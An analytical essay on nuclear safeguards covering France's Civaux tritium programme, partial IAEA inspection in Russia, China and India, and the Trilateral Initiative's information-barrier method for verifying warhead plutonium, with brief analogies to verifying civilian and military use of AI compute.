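French law separates civilian and defence nuclear work partly by site. The civilian nuclear safety authority oversees any "basic nuclear installation", such as a power station, while a separate defence authority oversees any "secret basic nuclear installation", which does work connected with defence. Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, uses both categories in its inventory. The two kinds of installation can be next to each other, as at Marcoule in southern France, where a civilian plant making plutonium fuel stands beside the CEA site whose earlier reactors made plutonium and tritium for weapons.

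French law also distinguishes civilian nuclear material from material that the state has assigned to the nuclear deterrent. Companies need a licence to hold civilian material and must account for it. Deterrent material has its own rules, and nobody outside the French state checks the account kept of it. On a shared site, the status of a can of plutonium therefore depends on how the state has classified it as well as on where it is kept.

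There is little sign that France now needs civilian plutonium for weapons. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, then said that uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War would be enough for the new ones. Her claim is plausible. *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new nuclear warheads* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that France has about 6 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons and that 300 warheads would contain about 1.2 tonnes. France has a similar surplus of highly enriched uranium.

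Tritium is different because it decays quickly. Its half-life is 12.3 years, so a stock loses about 5.5% a year. Weapons designers use it to strengthen the explosion, so a country that wants to keep its warheads working has to keep making it. Vautrin said a dedicated national programme would secure the supply.

### Tritium from the Civaux power station

France used to make its tritium in the CEA's reactors. On 18 March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced that EDF's two reactors at Civaux, in western France, would make it too. The Ministère des Armées, in *Déplacement du ministre des Armées à la centrale EDF de Civaux* (2024), said officials had been studying the idea since the 1990s.

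The process, as EDF (2024) describes it, uses neutrons that the reactor is already producing:

1. The CEA supplies a ceramic containing lithium-6, sealed inside two layers of metal.
2. EDF puts it into the reactor during refuelling. It goes in narrow tubes that run through the fuel assemblies and normally guide the control rods. Only 73 of the 205 assemblies have control rods, so 132 have free tubes, and EDF plans to use a small share of them.
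3. While the reactor generates electricity, lithium-6 atoms absorb neutrons and split into tritium and helium.
4. After one operating cycle, EDF takes the rods out and hands them to the CEA, which extracts the gas at its own site.

EDF says that Civaux will keep its civilian legal status, which is correct. It also says that there will be no military production at the plant, but this is true only if "production" means extracting the tritium, because the tritium forms inside EDF's reactors.

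Some of EDF's workers objected to the plan. FNME-CGT, the energy branch of the CGT union, condemned it in *Faire l'electricite de France, pas la guerre !* (2024), which means "Make France's electricity, not war!" Another union, FNEM-FO (2024), described the service as permanent and called the questions about it legitimate.

EDF planned to apply to the safety authority in September 2024 and begin a trial in 2025. Jacques Terracher and Michel Brun, writing in the Gazette nucléaire, a newsletter critical of the industry, reported that the trial had begun on reactor 2 in the summer of 2025. Their report draws on meetings of the plant's local information commission, where EDF and the CEA presented the project. EDF's press kit *La centrale nucléaire de Civaux* (2026) does not mention the irradiation, but it shows that both reactors refuelled in 2025, which is consistent with their report.

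If the report is right, Civaux was still at the trial stage at the end of 2026. Terracher and Brun say the test rods will stay in the reactor for about 18 months, until around the start of 2027, and then cool in a pool for one or two more cycles before the CEA can examine them. One cycle of cooling would end in mid-2028 and two in early 2030, so their date for industrial production, 2029 or 2030, leaves little room for delay. Production also needs the safety authority's approval. Once it starts, it could continue for as long as the plant operates, perhaps until 2060 or 2080.

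### Whether tritium counts as nuclear material

The IAEA does not classify tritium as nuclear material, since it is a form of hydrogen and cannot sustain a chain reaction. IAEA safeguards agreements apply only to uranium, thorium and plutonium. The Euratom Treaty's safeguards do not cover tritium either, and neither system covers lithium-6.

France therefore has nothing to withdraw from safeguards when the rods leave Civaux, and does not need to send a notice. Inspectors who checked every gram of uranium at the plant would find the accounts in order.

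French domestic law is stricter and extends its controls on sensitive nuclear material to tritium, which IRMa's *Protection des matières nucléaires sensibles*, a guide from a risk institute in Grenoble, lists among the materials needed for a thermonuclear weapon. These controls are meant to prevent theft and do not restrict the state's own use.

It is harder to decide whether EDF should declare a military use for the uranium fuel. The fuel will still generate electricity, which is its declared use, but some of its neutrons will make tritium for warheads, which is arguably a military use as well. On the other hand, the uranium never leaves the civilian plant and ends up as the same spent fuel. The Euratom Treaty does not settle the matter, because its drafters wrote the rules for material that moves from one use to another.

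Britain and the United States have both been more cautious than France about the fuel. Britain made tritium at Chapelcross in Scotland, in reactors it openly called defence reactors, and kept uranium for their fuel outside safeguards. From 1998 it put the reprocessing of their spent fuel under safeguards, so the plutonium from Chapelcross came under inspection but the tritium did not. The United States, like France, has turned to a commercial power station for tritium (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors*, 2024). But it fuels its tritium reactors only with uranium that carries no peaceful-use commitment to a foreign supplier.

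The same issue could arise for France if Civaux burned uranium from a country that sells it only for peaceful purposes. Article 77 would then require the Commission to decide whether making tritium breaks the supplier's condition. EDF's description of the service does not give the fuel's origin.

A second project at Civaux shows that safeguards categories have little to do with military purpose. Terracher and Brun report that EDF and the CEA also want to make plutonium-238 there by irradiating neptunium. They would use it in the neutron sources that help start new power reactors, because the usual material, californium, comes only from the United States and Russia. Safeguards agreements cover the product of this civilian project because it is plutonium, while the weapons project at the same site makes nothing that an inspector would record. The British agreement, for one, does let the state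 ask for an exemption if more than 80% of the plutonium is plutonium-238.

### Whether the boundary holds

For plutonium and enriched uranium, the boundary appears to have held in Britain since 1998. Comparable French figures are not public, so the case that it held in France rests more on the size of the country's military stock. This was an easy test in both countries, because neither government was short of material for weapons. Before 1994, Britain had a use for moving plutonium back and forth across the boundary, and it did so dozens of times, as the agreement allowed.

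Precise civilian figures can also give a false impression of how much outsiders know about a country's nuclear material as a whole. *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), the UK Ministry of Defence's review of its own plutonium since the start of the weapons programme, found 0.29 tonnes more in stock than the records implied. The excess equals about 36 significant quantities. The ministry considered it reasonable, given the poor records from the early years. Nobody outside the government could check this explanation, and unrecorded early transfers from civilian reactors could account for part of the excess.

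Civaux tests the civil-military boundary more than any of the withdrawals do. France needs tritium, has a civilian plant that can make it, and can use the plant without breaking a safeguards rule. The boundary applies to certain materials, so it does little to separate the two industries. A civilian operator can provide reactors, skilled staff and neutrons to the weapons programme while its uranium stays where the accounts place it.

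AI data centres would be even easier to share between civilian and military users. A company could rent the same chips to a bank in the morning and a defence ministry in the afternoon, and an inspector who only counted the chips would not detect the military work. An agreement that exempted military AI but covered civilian data centres would therefore have to require operators to declare their work for defence customers and how much compute it used.

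## Partial inspection in the Soviet Union, China and India

For decades, at least one outside inspectorate could enter nearly every civilian nuclear plant in Britain and France. The Soviet Union and China had no equivalent of Euratom, so outsiders could enter only the few plants that each government had listed and the IAEA had selected. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, accepted much wider inspections than either country. To get foreign reactors and fuel, it gave up the right to take its civilian reactors out of safeguards.

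### Why the Soviet Union waited until 1985

The Soviet Union had little to gain from matching President Johnson's offer in 1967, since it hardly competed with West German and Japanese companies. It probably also had more to hide. One ministry ran both the weapons programme and most of the civilian fuel industry, and reactors near Tomsk in Siberia produced electricity and weapons plutonium at the same time. Inspectors there could hardly have avoided seeing the military work.

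By 1982 the United States, Britain and France all had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA. In June that year the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told a UN session on disarmament that his country would open some civilian plants too. The Soviet Union and the IAEA signed an agreement in February 1985, and it took effect on 10 June, a few months before the NPT review conference. According to von Baeckmann, the conference expressed satisfaction that four of the five nuclear-weapon states now had agreements. The timing suggests that the Soviet government wanted the diplomatic credit.

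The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) describes the Soviet offer in its preamble as "an act of good will" meant to encourage other countries to join the NPT and accept safeguards. The offer covers "several nuclear power stations and nuclear research reactors" but doesn't mention enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or plutonium stores, which handle the material easiest to turn into a bomb.

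The American agreement includes every facility except those the government excludes for national security, whereas the Soviet agreement includes only those the government chose to add. The Soviet agreement needs no national security exclusion because the government could leave a sensitive plant off the list. It could also remove a plant whenever it saw fit, and it could withdraw material just by notifying the IAEA, which ended safeguards on that material.

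The inspections were supposed to be as strict as those at similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons. The agreement also required the IAEA to use them to improve its techniques. The power reactor that inspectors visited in 1986 was among the most modern in the country, according to von Baeckmann.

### Russia and the fuel reserve at Angarsk

Russia took over the Soviet agreement. In 2024 the IAEA had only one Russian facility under safeguards. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) lists it as a "separate storage facility" without naming it, but it is almost certainly the uranium store at Angarsk in Siberia.

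Russia and the IAEA agreed in 2010 to keep a reserve of about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, enough for roughly two full fuel loads for a large power reactor. If suppliers cut off a country for political reasons, it can ask the IAEA for uranium from the reserve. The IAEA buys the uranium from Russia and passes it on. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

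Safeguards at Angarsk are useful because they assure possible customers that the uranium is really there. They reveal little that Russia would want to keep secret, since it set the uranium aside for foreign power stations from the start. But they give no information about the rest of Russia's nuclear industry. Russia declared 66.1 tonnes of civilian plutonium for 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). That is more than 8,000 significant quantities, and IAEA inspectors check none of it if Angarsk is the only selected facility.

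Russia's Additional Protocol has no provision for complementary access, which would let inspectors visit places outside their routine inspections. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the Chinese and Indian protocols have no such provision either.

### What China offered and what the IAEA selected

Although China did not join the NPT until March 1992, it announced at the IAEA's annual conference in September 1985 that it would open some civilian plants to inspection. It had joined the IAEA in 1984, and by the time of the conference it was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not offered any plants for inspection. The announcement surprised the other delegates and came soon after the first inspection in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

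It signed its agreement on 20 September 1988, and the agreement came into force a year later. The text, in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), gives China the same control over the list and the same right to withdraw material as the Soviet Union had. There are two important differences:

- The Chinese agreement does not promise that inspections will match those in countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA follows the procedures in the agreement itself.
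- If China has promised a foreign supplier that certain material will be under safeguards, it can ask the IAEA to apply them under this agreement. It can also ask for those safeguards to continue if the main agreement ends.

The second difference suggests that trade was one of China's motives. In the mid-1980s China was arranging to buy its first large power reactors from France. The preamble does not mention the NPT, but it records China's promises to use imported nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to require safeguards on its exports.

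China has now offered 30 facilities for inspection, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They include ordinary power reactors, a heavy-water reactor, research reactors, a gas-cooled reactor, an enrichment plant and a production line for reactor fuel. China had 59 power reactors in operation at the end of 2025. If each entry is a single reactor or plant, the list leaves out at least half of them.

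The IAEA had two of the 30 facilities under safeguards in 2024, a power reactor and an enrichment plant. The reactor is probably the gas-cooled one at Shidao Bay, since the ministry says the IAEA selected it and developed a new inspection method for it with China. Its fuel consists of hundreds of thousands of small balls, which inspectors can't count one by one as they do ordinary fuel assemblies. The enrichment plant is probably the one at Hanzhong, which uses Russian centrifuges.

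The ministry does not mention any reprocessing plant or fast reactor among the 30 facilities. Other governments worry most about these parts of China's civilian industry.

### The plutonium that China stopped reporting

The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* records that in 1997 nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon states, told the agency they would follow common guidelines on managing plutonium. Under the guidelines, each country publishes its civilian plutonium stock every year. China declared 13.8 kg of separated plutonium at the end of 2010 and 40.9 kg, about five significant quantities, at the end of 2016.

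China filed that last report in 2017. As of 2 March 2026, it had filed nothing for 2017 to 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) dates the end of reporting to 2016, the last year the Chinese figures cover. The guidelines are voluntary, so China did not break an agreement by stopping. Its foreign ministry says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on national conditions, but does not discuss the missing reports.

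Since then, China's ability to make civilian plutonium has grown. A pilot reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, in Gansu province, can treat 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year. A plant with four times that capacity has started up in the same province, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026). Kobayashi's *Satellite Image Analysis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from steam visible beside the plant since January. At full capacity, the new plant would separate about two tonnes of plutonium a year, nearly 50 times the last stock China declared. A second plant should follow soon.

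In a year and a half, the first plant could separate more plutonium than China's entire military stock of about 2.9 tonnes. The plant's plutonium would come from ordinary power-station fuel and would be less convenient for weapons than the military material, but still usable.

China says it needs the plutonium for fast reactors, which run on plutonium or on uranium more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. It has built two, called CFR-600s, on Changbiao Island, on the coast facing Taiwan. A fast reactor can also make plutonium in a "blanket" of uranium around its core, and this plutonium is especially good for weapons. In 2023, before the first reactor was due to start, US intelligence officials forecast that it could help China increase its warheads as much as fourfold in 12 years (The Japan Times, 2023). Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at the UN's disarmament research institute,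 thought the programme might be entirely civilian but said the end of plutonium reporting made him nervous.

The fuel supply gives some reason to doubt the American forecast. Russia supplied highly enriched uranium for the first CFR-600, and an industry source told the International Panel on Fissile Materials that the second is using Russian fuel too. Russia's terms forbid military use of anything the reactors make with its fuel and technology. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, doubts that Russia would enforce these terms. Russia might not find out about a violation, and if it did, enforcing them would risk the rest of its nuclear trade with China.

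China may also stop depending on Russian fuel. By November 2024 it had completed a plant that makes mixed plutonium-uranium fuel. If the second reactor switched to this fuel, it would need about one tonne of plutonium a year, which is half of what the new reprocessing plant can separate. The rest would add to the civilian stock unless China built more fast reactors.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, estimates that China could make about 100 warheads a year from civilian plutonium in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if it ignored the political risks. This estimate of capacity is not evidence of a plan. No public evidence shows that China has used civilian plutonium in weapons, but outsiders cannot rule it out without inspections or declarations, and they have neither.

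Adding the reprocessing plants to the list would help if the IAEA then selected them for inspection, because inspectors could measure the plutonium as it came out. China could still withdraw it for weapons by notifying the IAEA, but the agency would know the amount.

### How India divided its reactors

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late for the NPT to count it as a nuclear-weapon state. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries coordinate their rules, required countries without that status to accept comprehensive safeguards before its members would sell them reactors or fuel. Ramachandran explains that this shut India out, because it would not put its weapons programme under inspection. By 2006 India was running short of uranium for its reactors, according to Dawn's *Facts on India's N-plants* (2006).

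President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in July 2005 on a way around the rule. India would separate its civilian and military facilities and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. The United States would change its own law and persuade the other suppliers to make an exception. India presented its separation plan in March 2006. The IAEA's Board approved a safeguards agreement in August 2008, and the suppliers granted the exception in September.

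The plan covered the 22 power reactors, other than fast breeders, that India was running or building. The journalist Varadarajan (2006) published the names of the reactors that India would offer for inspection, with dates.

| Group | Reactors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Under safeguards already, or due to be | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 6 |
| Added by the separation plan, 2007–14 | Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 |
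| Left outside | Madras 1–2, Tarapur 3–4, Kaiga 1–4 | 8 |

India said that the plan would raise the share of its power-reactor capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65%. This overstates what the bargain added, because Kudankulam's two large Russian reactors, still under construction in 2006, would have come under safeguards anyway. The eight reactors that the plan added to safeguards had a capacity of 220 megawatts each, or 1,760 megawatts out of a planned 6,730. They account for only about 26 of the 46 percentage points.

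India alone decided whether to class each reactor as civilian or military. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) calls the choice "solely an Indian determination". The main test was whether safeguards would harm national security. The ministry would also exclude a facility with no military role from safeguards if it stood in a larger complex that had one, much as the American agreement can exclude a whole plant. It argued that separating civilian and military facilities was unusually hard for India because its weapons programme had grown out of its research on nuclear power.

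Besides the eight power reactors, India excluded two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, saying the technology was still at the research stage. It agreed to safeguards at the Tarapur reprocessing plant only during "campaigns", when the plant is processing safeguarded fuel. The nine research institutes it declared civilian had nothing for inspectors to check.

The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, reported that American experts judged such a plan by both the number and the types of facilities it covered. The plan was weaker when judged on both than on the number alone (14 out of 22), because breeders and reprocessing plants matter more for weapons than most power reactors do.

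### Why India cannot withdraw its reactors

India was free to choose which facilities to list, but it has very little freedom afterwards. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) has no clause allowing India to withdraw material by giving notice, as the five nuclear-weapon states can. As in other item-specific agreements, India promises not to use anything covered by the agreement for a military purpose. Safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly decide that the facility is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work.

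In India, safeguards also follow the material. To move 20 kg of plutonium from a safeguarded store to a plant not on its list, India would have to tell the IAEA beforehand and wait for the agency to arrange inspections at the plant, which would then be under safeguards for as long as the plutonium was there. Russia or China could end safeguards on the same 20 kg by giving notice that it was withdrawing the material.

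| | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the list | The government | The government | The government |
| What the IAEA may inspect | Facilities it selects from the list | Facilities it selects from the list | Everything on the list |
| Taking material for military use | Allowed after notice | Allowed after notice | Forbidden |
| Removing a working facility | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
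| Ending the agreement | Six months' notice, if it no longer serves its purpose | Six months' notice, if it no longer serves its purpose | Only by mutual consent, or once safeguards have ended on every item |
| Facilities under safeguards in 2024 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

India's 16 facilities include 11 entries for power reactors, fewer than the 14 in the plan, probably because the IAEA counts some pairs of reactors as one facility.

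The preamble gives India one possible way out of safeguards, because it allows India to take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign suppliers cut off their fuel. India had reason to worry about a cutoff, since the United States had stopped supplying Tarapur after the 1974 test. In 2006 the United States promised to support a fuel reserve large enough to cover disruptions over the reactors' lifetime.

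The agreement does not define "corrective measures", and an Indian government might claim that they include taking a reactor out of safeguards to run it on fuel from the military side. In *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, a critical Indian account, Chellaney (2008) argues that the rest of the agreement rules this out. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that safeguards could end only as the agreement provides. Their reading is stronger, since a vague phrase in a preamble is a poor basis for overriding detailed rules on termination.

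### Whether imported fuel helped the weapons programme

Critics objected that India could obey every rule and still use the deal to make more weapons. It would use imported uranium only in safeguarded reactors, but this would free its own uranium for reactors outside safeguards.

One of India's 220-megawatt reactors normally uses about 30 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so on a rough calculation, importing fuel for the eight added reactors would save about 250 tonnes of domestic uranium a year. Making plutonium suited to weapons takes about seven times as much uranium, because the operator removes the fuel after a much shorter time. The uranium saved would be enough to run one unsafeguarded reactor in this way, which would use about 220 tonnes a year and make about 200 kg of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities.

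Zia Mian and three other physicists from India and Pakistan similarly estimated in 2006 that India could make up to 200 kg a year if it could refuel and reprocess quickly enough. The two reactors that then supplied India's weapons programme made roughly 30 kg a year. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist who supported the deal, had recommended in December 2005 that India list as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons.

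The Indian government replied that the bargain had never been meant to limit its arsenal. Outlook India reported that Singh told Parliament there would be "no capping of our strategic programme". According to the separation plan, both governments had agreed on this, and India's duty was to keep foreign supplies in civilian use. Supporters such as Ashley Tellis, an American analyst, added that India had far more uranium in the ground than its weapons needed. On this view, the shortage came from slow mining and would have ended without imports.

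The reply about reserves is reasonable for the long run, but the shortage was immediate, and imports eased it. The reply about the purpose of the bargain doesn't answer the objection. Still, India seems to have made far less weapons plutonium than the critics feared. At 200 kg a year it would have made well over two tonnes by now, but outside estimates put its stock below one tonne. India probably used some of the uranium it saved to generate electricity at the eight reactors outside safeguards, which could not use imported fuel.

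An agreement on AI chips could have the same weakness. Suppose a country could buy foreign chips only if inspectors monitored the data centres that used them. It could put the foreign chips in civilian data centres and move its own chips to military ones. The inspectors would find every foreign chip in place, even though the purchase had increased the country's military compute.

### What each state gained from its list

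The Soviet Union gained diplomatic credit before the 1985 conference by opening just a few reactors to inspection. A longer list would have revealed more without adding much credit. Angarsk fits the same explanation, because Russia opened the one store where inspection made its offer to foreign customers more convincing.

China gained credit too, but it also needed to reassure foreign suppliers, which probably explains part of its longer list. Canada almost certainly supplied the heavy-water reactor, and Russia supplied the centrifuges. The gas-cooled reactor, however, is a Chinese design, and China may hope that a proven inspection method will help sell it abroad. China would gain little from listing its reprocessing plants, and inspectors would learn how much plutonium it was making.

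Of the three countries, India gained the most from accepting safeguards and also gave up the most. Only safeguarded reactors could use imported fuel, so India benefited directly from each reactor it placed under safeguards. Suppliers also needed the safeguards to last, since otherwise India could have accepted the fuel and then withdrawn the reactors. Trade therefore explains why India's commitments are broader and firmer than those of Russia or China, but not why India left out eight power reactors that could also have used foreign fuel. The government valued its freedom to use those eight for weapons, or at least to keep inspectors away from them, more than the extra uranium.

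India also promised to put all its future civilian reactors under safeguards. These must include any reactor it buys abroad, but the government alone decides which of the reactors it builds itself are civilian.

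## Inspecting material released from weapons programmes

Russia, China and India kept inspectors away from anything with a military use. The United States offered more access in September 1993, when President Clinton told the UN General Assembly that the country would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a way to inspect the secret parts of dismantled warheads and keep their plutonium out of weapons permanently, and they found a method that neither country ever used.

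### Twelve tonnes from the American stockpile

Clinton's offer had a diplomatic purpose. NPT members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, which commits them under Article VI to work towards nuclear disarmament. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the inspections were meant to show that the United States was dismantling warheads openly and irreversibly.

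The government added storerooms at weapons sites to the list of eligible facilities under its existing safeguards agreement. The dates below come from *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards*, an account of the first visits, and from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*.

| Site | Surplus material | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
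| Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 10 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium | From September 1994 |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | From December 1994; IAEA removed most of its seals in April 2005 |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium | 1995 to 2003 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Plutonium, including the Rocky Flats material | From 2003 |

Hanford and Rocky Flats together had two tonnes of plutonium under safeguards, or 250 significant quantities. If the Oak Ridge uranium was 93% uranium-235, it added about 370 significant quantities. Inspectors also watched operators dilute highly enriched uranium to reactor grade at plants in Virginia and Ohio. By 2007 the inspectors had made almost 500 inspections at six American sites.

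These were real inspections of material from the weapons programme. The Oak Ridge storeroom was inside the plant that made and dismantled uranium parts for warheads, so the IAEA learned how to work under a defence site's restrictions. But the 12 tonnes were only about 6% of the more than 200 tonnes the government had declared surplus.

The United States could also take the material back by giving notice. According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, the Bush administration had proposed moving the ten tonnes at Oak Ridge to the navy's fuel reserve. In exchange, it would offer 17.4 tonnes of less enriched uranium, which operators would dilute for reactors. By 2020, the Oak Ridge storeroom had left the inspection programme and only the Savannah River vault remained.

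Moving the uranium to the navy would have returned inspected material to military use without breaking any promise to keep it out of warheads. In 2005 the government set aside 160 tonnes of uranium from the weapons stockpile for naval reactors, according to Y-12's *Naval Reactors*.

### Secrets in a sealed container

Nothing about the plutonium under inspection was secret, which made inspecting it easier. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Efforts to place excess military fissile materials under international controls* (1998) lists 50 tonnes of surplus American plutonium. Two tonnes were under safeguards, and the government had offered another 15, mostly in unclassified forms. The remaining 33 tonnes were mostly weapon-grade metal in classified forms.

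Material is in classified form if its shape, size or composition would reveal how to design or make a weapon, according to a policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute. The obvious example is a pit, the plutonium core of a warhead. Normal safeguards measurements would reveal these details to inspectors, many of whom come from countries without nuclear weapons. Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states from helping such countries build a bomb.

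The two governments could have avoided the problem by turning the plutonium into reactor fuel before it was inspected. According to Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, they agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes each, mostly in this way, and the work would have taken about 20 years (*Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, 2001). But waiting for the fuel would have left much of the plutonium uninspected for decades.

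Russian officials raised the idea of a joint project with the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, in 1996. That September he launched the Trilateral Initiative with Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, and the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary. Their experts held about 98 meetings over the next six years.

The group first had to decide how much to verify, and it settled on accepting classified objects without trying to prove that they came from warheads. Shea (2008), in *The Trilateral Initiative*, says the group rejected two other aims because they were too difficult and would have put secrets at too much risk. One was to follow each warhead from its missile to the dismantling plant, and the other was to confirm that an object was part of a particular warhead model. To recognise a warhead part, for example, the IAEA would have needed reference data on the design.

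### How the measurement worked

The experts looked for an instrument too crude to detect anything secret but good enough to be useful. They found none, so they chose sensitive instruments and hid the readings from the inspectors. The instruments would check three unclassified properties, or "attributes", which the International Panel on Fissile Materials sets out in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*.

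| Question | Measurement | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the container hold plutonium? | Gamma rays | Plutonium's characteristic energies are present |
| Is it weapon-grade? | Gamma rays | No more than 0.1 g of plutonium-240 for each gram of plutonium-239 |
| Is there enough of it? | Neutrons and gamma rays | The mass is above a minimum agreed for the site |

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 works as a test for weapon-grade plutonium because fuel that stays in a reactor longer builds up more plutonium-240. Weapon-grade plutonium is typically more than 93% plutonium-239, while plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel contains far too much plutonium-240 to pass the test.

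An inspection would go like this:

1. The host country's staff bring a sealed container to the instrument. Inspectors check its tag and seal but never see inside.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays. Each form of plutonium gives off its own set, so the strength of the signals shows the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.
3. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive in groups, a sign that atoms are splitting by themselves. Plutonium-240 causes about 98% of these events in weapon-grade plutonium, so the count gives its mass.
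4. A computer calculates the total mass and compares the results with the agreed limits.
5. For each question, a green light comes on for a pass or a red light for a failure. Inspectors see nothing else.

Suppose the neutron count shows 226 g of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show a ratio of 0.06. Dividing 226 by 0.06 gives about 3,770 g of plutonium-239, for a total of roughly 4 kg. If the agreed minimum is 3 kg, all three lights turn green. They would also turn green for 3.1 kg or 6 kg, so inspectors could not work out how much plutonium a warhead contains.

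The computer and detectors sit inside an enclosure called an information barrier. It keeps the readings in and blocks outside signals that could interfere with the result. If anyone opens it, a security device shuts the system down.

The hidden readings limit what the IAEA can conclude. In the example, a container would still pass if someone removed 900 g. Inspectors would therefore use the lights to accept a container and then rely on seals to show that nobody had opened it since. Russian weapons laboratories proposed new seals for this purpose, and Sandia National Laboratory in the United States offered sensors that could report by radio from thousands of containers.

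The test also cannot show that the plutonium was ever in a warhead. A country could submit weapon-grade metal from a storeroom and leave its arsenal untouched. This matters if the purpose is to prove disarmament, but much less if it is to keep a known amount of plutonium out of weapons.

Inspectors could not check every container. Shea says the group informally planned its sampling around the loss of 1% of the monitored stock, which it thought might signal a strategic change. For a stock of 34 tonnes, 1% is 340 kg, or more than 42 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The looser standard was reasonable for countries that already had thousands of warheads, because 8 kg would have changed little.

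The plutonium's composition would still be secret when it reached a plant that turned weapon parts into powder for fuel. Inspectors would check containers at the entrance with the lights and measure the powder normally at the exit. The operator could disguise the composition by mixing in civilian plutonium, up to 12% of the weight of the weapons plutonium, without letting inspectors measure the civilian plutonium's composition. The experts agreed on this approach in general but never worked out the arrangements for a particular plant.

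### Whether inspectors could trust the instrument

The information barrier prevented inspectors from checking a green light against the readings behind it. The host country would build the instrument itself to be sure that it leaked nothing, so the IAEA had to be sure that the host had not wired the lights to always turn green. In 2001 Shea called this the agency's most challenging task.

The IAEA would not have solved its problem by supplying the instrument itself. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that the host, Russia or the United States, would have examined the instrument by secret methods, and the IAEA would then have had to make sure that nobody had altered it. A host that rejected the instrument might have kept it and given no reason.

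The group agreed that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together. They also planned to test it with plutonium samples known to pass or fail each question, which would catch an instrument whose light was always green. These tests would be less effective against a hidden switch that made the instrument work correctly only during testing, so inspectors would still need confidence in the hardware and software. They would need the same confidence for privacy-preserving checks on AI compute.

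The parties demonstrated some of the monitoring equipment at the IAEA's annual conference in 1999. American and Russian scientists, including some from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and a Russian weapons institute, continued the work after the Initiative ended and demonstrated a prototype of the complete instrument in 2009. Mayhew reports that the results satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA never independently checked the prototype. The tests are therefore good evidence that the barrier could protect secrets, but weaker evidence that an outside inspector could have relied on the lights.

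The group produced no similar method for highly enriched uranium, although the Initiative was supposed to cover it. This was a large omission, since uranium made up 174 tonnes of the first American surplus, according to Y-12's *Nuclear Material Disposition*.

### The bar on return to weapons

The legal experts decided that the existing voluntary offer agreements were unsuitable because they let a state withdraw its material and let the IAEA skip inspections when money is short. Amending them would have required such large changes that the nuclear-weapon states might have appeared to be getting special terms.

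The group instead drafted a separate model agreement, which reached its ninth version in November 2001. Each state would decide what to submit and when, but it could not then reverse that decision and had to accept inspections. The state could not use the material for any military purpose, so a transfer to the navy like the one proposed at Oak Ridge would have broken the agreement.

Inspections could end only if the state exported the plutonium to a country where it would be under safeguards, or if the IAEA decided that the plutonium had been used up or was too diluted to recover in practice. The parties also discussed letting a state substitute an equivalent amount of other material.

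Russia and the United States disagreed about when plutonium becomes practically irrecoverable. In the parallel talks on disposing of the 34 tonnes, one proposal was to seal plutonium in glass with highly radioactive waste. Mayhew reports that Russian experts thought this too easy to undo. The Americans replied that the radiation would deter anyone from trying, especially since the United States had other plutonium in storage that would be easier to use.

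Shea describes the agreement as legally ready in 2002, with some details left to negotiate. Mayhew lists irreversibility among the problems that remained unsolved. Both descriptions may be fair, because a text can forbid withdrawal while leaving open when inspections may stop. But the question of when inspections may stop was more than a detail, because the agreement's main purpose was permanence.

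### Why neither country put it into use

In September 2002 the two ministers and the IAEA's Director General declared the work a success and ended it. Russia and the United States could then each negotiate an agreement with the IAEA. The three officials also told their experts to start discussing further cooperation without delay and planned to meet again a year later, but neither the discussions nor the meeting took place.

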